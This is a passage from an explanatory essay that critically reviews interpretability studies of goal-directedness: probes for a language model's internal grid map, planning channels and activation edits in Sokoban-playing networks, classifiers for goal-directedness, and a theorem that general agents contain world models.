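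The map was coarse. It identified 83–99% of goals and 72–100% of the marker's positions, depending on the size of the grid, but it also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal or the marker, and it often missed walls. Even on 15-by-15 grids, its best guesses for the goal and the marker were each less than two squares off on average. The overall accuracy is harder to interpret. If the outer squares are always walls, as in the prompt's example, a probe can get 40 of the 121 squares on an 11-by-11 grid right from their coordinates alone. Accuracy on the goal and the marker is better evidence because their positions vary.

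Next, Arghal and colleagues measured how often the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. The average was 82.5%, compared with about 87% on the real grid, so the decoded map predicted the model's moves slightly less well.

On average, 57.9% of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map, ranging from 37.4% on the most maze-like grids to 88.4% on grids with few walls. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

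They don't say what chance would give. On an open 7-by-7 grid, 1.75 of the four moves are optimal on average, so a random move would be optimal on an unrelated map about 44% of the time. The decoded map resembles the real grid, though, so a move that is wrong on one will often be wrong on the other. That should lower the chance figure, as should walls. The 57.9% may therefore be well above chance, but we don't know by how much. We could estimate the chance figure by taking the real grid, shifting the marker and the goal at random by distances similar to the probe's errors, and counting how many of the wrong moves become optimal.

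They also found that, of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 86.6% were right on the real 7-by-7 grids and 61.1% on the real 15-by-15 ones. Combining the figures suggests that on the largest grids, about 13% of all moves were right only on the decoded map and another 13% only on the real grid. On the smallest grids, the shares were about 1% and 9%. At every size, moves that were right on only one of the two were right on the real grid at least as often as on the decoded map. This is rather weak support for the idea that the model was acting on the decoded map, though errors in the probe could be hiding a real effect.

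When Arghal and colleagues allowed several likely positions for the marker and the goal, the decoded map's score rose above the real grid's. But almost any move is more likely to suit one of several positions than a single one, so this result also needs a comparison with chance.

Another probe predicted up to ten future moves at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model's reasoning and 66.5% after it, compared with 25% for guessing. At best, it got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing among four directions. That baseline seems too low, because a probe that could detect only which two directions led towards the goal, and guessed between them, would get all five right about 3% of the time. There is good evidence that the model represents its next move, but weaker evidence that it represents a long route.

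Finally, they tested whether changing the activations changed the model's behaviour. They recorded activations on one grid and inserted them into a run on another, where the marker or the goal was in a different place. Inserting them into a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Inserting them into every layer at once always changed it, provided they were inserted at the text of the grid or immediately before the answer. In 144 control runs, where the correct move was the same on both grids, the model's move did not change.

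The success with every layer isn't surprising, since replacing everything the model has computed about a grid is close to giving it a different grid. The failures with single layers don't show that the model doesn't use the map, because the other layers still held the original information. Experimenters can read the map, but nobody has yet shown that the model uses it.

### Routes inside a Sokoban player

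The causal evidence is better for networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. The networks are recurrent and typically pass their activations through three layers three times before each move. Nobody programmed them with a model of the game. Their activations form grids, called channels, that match the board square by square.

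Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes on the network's activations to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than similar ones trained only on the board. Together, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the experimenters made the network wait five steps before acting, which gave it 15 more rounds of computation.

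They then edited the network's activations on levels with a short route and a long one, where it normally took the short one. They added activations that the probe associated with "never" to squares on the short route, and those it associated with an arrow to the square at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the network solved the level by the long route. The table shows the success rates on 200 levels of each kind, with random edits of similar size for comparison.

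| Layer edited | Player's route | Player's route, random edit | Box's route | Box's route, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits did surprisingly well, though their success varied widely. Perhaps many large disturbances are enough to divert the network from the short route. The clearest result is therefore the 80.6% against 4.1% for boxes in the third layer. The network still had to solve the rest of the level, so these results show more than forced moves.

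Taufeeque and colleagues used difficult levels from a standard collection. Their probe predicted the direction of box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. When they edited the direction in which a box was due to move, the network pushed the box that way 49.3% of the time. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without leaving the box obviously stuck. Edits to the player's direction worked much less often, at 7.1% and 20.7% on the same two measures. When they stopped enforcing a poor plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it, which is a form of persistence after an internal disturbance.

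They found little evidence of search at that stage. They couldn't find a value attached to each plan, and the benefit of extra thinking time wasn't related to how many positions a standard search program had to examine. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not explicitly generate several plans and choose the one with the highest value.

A later study examined how the network builds its routes. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected all 96 channels by hand and identified 59 that held parts of routes. Erasing what these channels remembered from the previous step cut the rate of solved levels by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 route channels chosen at random cut it by 41.3%, so the difference wasn't just due to the number of channels. The network builds a route as follows:

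1. The picture of the board activates short pieces of route beside the boxes and targets.
2. The network's weights extend these pieces a little at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a piece and can erase it.
4. Where two directions compete on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

To test the last step, they removed the weights that let the "down" and "right" channels suppress each other. Two equally good routes then stayed active together. They found the same kinds of weights in four other networks they had trained separately. When they multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, a network trained only on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level.

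Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that this network is a mesa-optimizer and that the strength of each route serves as a learned value. There is a good case that the network searches, because it builds alternatives, drops the ones that hit obstacles and selects among the rest. The case that it explicitly represents an objective is weaker. Training penalized every step, but the strength of a route doesn't reflect its length. The network prefers short routes because their pieces join up sooner, and the experimenters exploited this to make it take the longer of two routes. Water poured into a maze also tends to reach the exit first by the shortest route, without representing length.

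These edits changed the route but not the goal, since the boxes still had to end up on the targets. The 2024 study came closest to replacing a goal when it probed for which target came next and edited that information. The edits had the intended effect only 4.6% of the time on average, and 13.2% in the most favourable comparison. A more convincing experiment would make the network treat an empty square as a target and push a box there around unfamiliar walls. It could sensibly start with the eight channels that the 2025 study found, which mostly represent the positions of targets, boxes and the player.

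### Detecting the training method by mistake

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried a more general approach that didn't involve finding any particular goal. They produced some policies at random, some by optimizing for random rewards throughout an environment, and some by optimizing for rewards in only a few places. The last method should favour policies that look further ahead. A classifier then estimated which of two methods had produced a given policy. The policy's score was the odds that it came from the method meant to be more goal-directed, so a probability of 0.8 gave a score of 0.8/0.2, or 4.

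To adapt this to language models, they trained Meta's LLaMA-2-7B further on mathematics problems. Some versions learned from their errors on every token, and others from only one or ten random tokens in each text. A classifier trained on activations from one set of problems ranked the versions correctly on another set, with the one-token version furthest from the version that used every token.

Xu and Rivera accept that the classifier may have detected features of the training process in general. A model that learns from one random token in each text gets less feedback, but it is still learning to predict text, and the method doesn't give it a more distant outcome to pursue.

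One of their own tests adds to this doubt. They took policies trained to drive a taxi in a simple game and changed 70 to 80 actions in each, so that the taxi got stuck in loops. Their classifiers rated the damaged policies about as goal-directed as the originals. A more informative test would compare networks that had the same kind of training but differ in whether they pursue the outcome when conditions change.

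Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that probes can find goals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and gave the networks' weights to a separate classifier, which identified the tasks no better than chance. They argue that different systems can realize the same goal in so many ways that no internal feature identifies it in all of them. This seems a weak argument against the Sokoban results, because Bush and colleagues read one network's activations while it was playing and then checked their readings by intervening. That method could work even if every network represented its goal differently.

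They also object that part of a goal may lie outside the system. A mouse may be searching for cheese while representing only something yellow. If so, a probe alone couldn't show whether the goal is cheese or something yellow, and the experimenter would still need the test with the yellow wax.

### A world model without a goal

To compare routes, a network needs to predict where its moves lead. GPT-OSS-20B's decoded map only records where things are, while the Sokoban network's weights also capture where a push takes a box. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that sufficiently capable agents must have learned a world model, which it defines as estimates of how likely each next state is, given the current state and action.

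Their theorem assumes a finite environment whose rules don't change, in which the agent can always see the current state and get from any state to any other. The experimenter gives the agent a goal, such as reaching one state and then another, and its actions depend on that goal. For every goal with up to n successive parts, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. (The proof needs only a small subset of these goals.) The experimenter can then work out a world model from the agent's choices alone, and the error in each probability is at most:

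√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

P is the true probability. Suppose a step on an icy floor goes the intended way with probability 0.75, and the agent does at least 80% as well as possible, so δ is 0.2. The error is then at most 0.22 if the agent can handle goals with 11 parts, and at most 0.07 if it can handle goals with 101 parts.

The proof gives the agent either-or goals and observes which alternative it pursues. For example, an agent about to take the icy step 100 times might have to choose in advance whether to aim for going the intended way at most k times or more than k times. A perfect agent will choose "more than k" when k is 74 or lower and "at most k" when k is 75 or higher. From this switch, the experimenter can infer that the probability of going the intended way is about 0.75.

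An agent that only has to achieve goals on its next step doesn't need a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the environment's transition probabilities. They also tried their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and it recovered fairly accurate models even though the agents failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see the whole state and to less general agents.

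This result is much stronger than Conant and Ashby's, which counted a list with three entries as a model. But as Richens and colleagues make clear, it doesn't show how an agent stores its knowledge or that the agent uses it to plan. A huge table with the right action for every goal and situation would satisfy the assumptions, so we can't use the theorem to tell whether an agent searches for answers or looks them up.

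A world model doesn't identify a goal either. In the theorem, the experimenter supplies the goal, and the same world model serves for every goal. Richens and colleagues describe how two of the three elements, a world model, a goal and a policy, can be used to work out the third. Planning uses a world model and a goal to find a policy. Methods that infer goals from behaviour use a policy and a world model to find a goal, while the new theorem uses a policy and a goal to find a world model. An experimenter who doesn't know a network's goal therefore can't use the theorem to find it. A network that heads for the top right-hand corner could have just as good a model of walls and moves as one that heads for the marked square.
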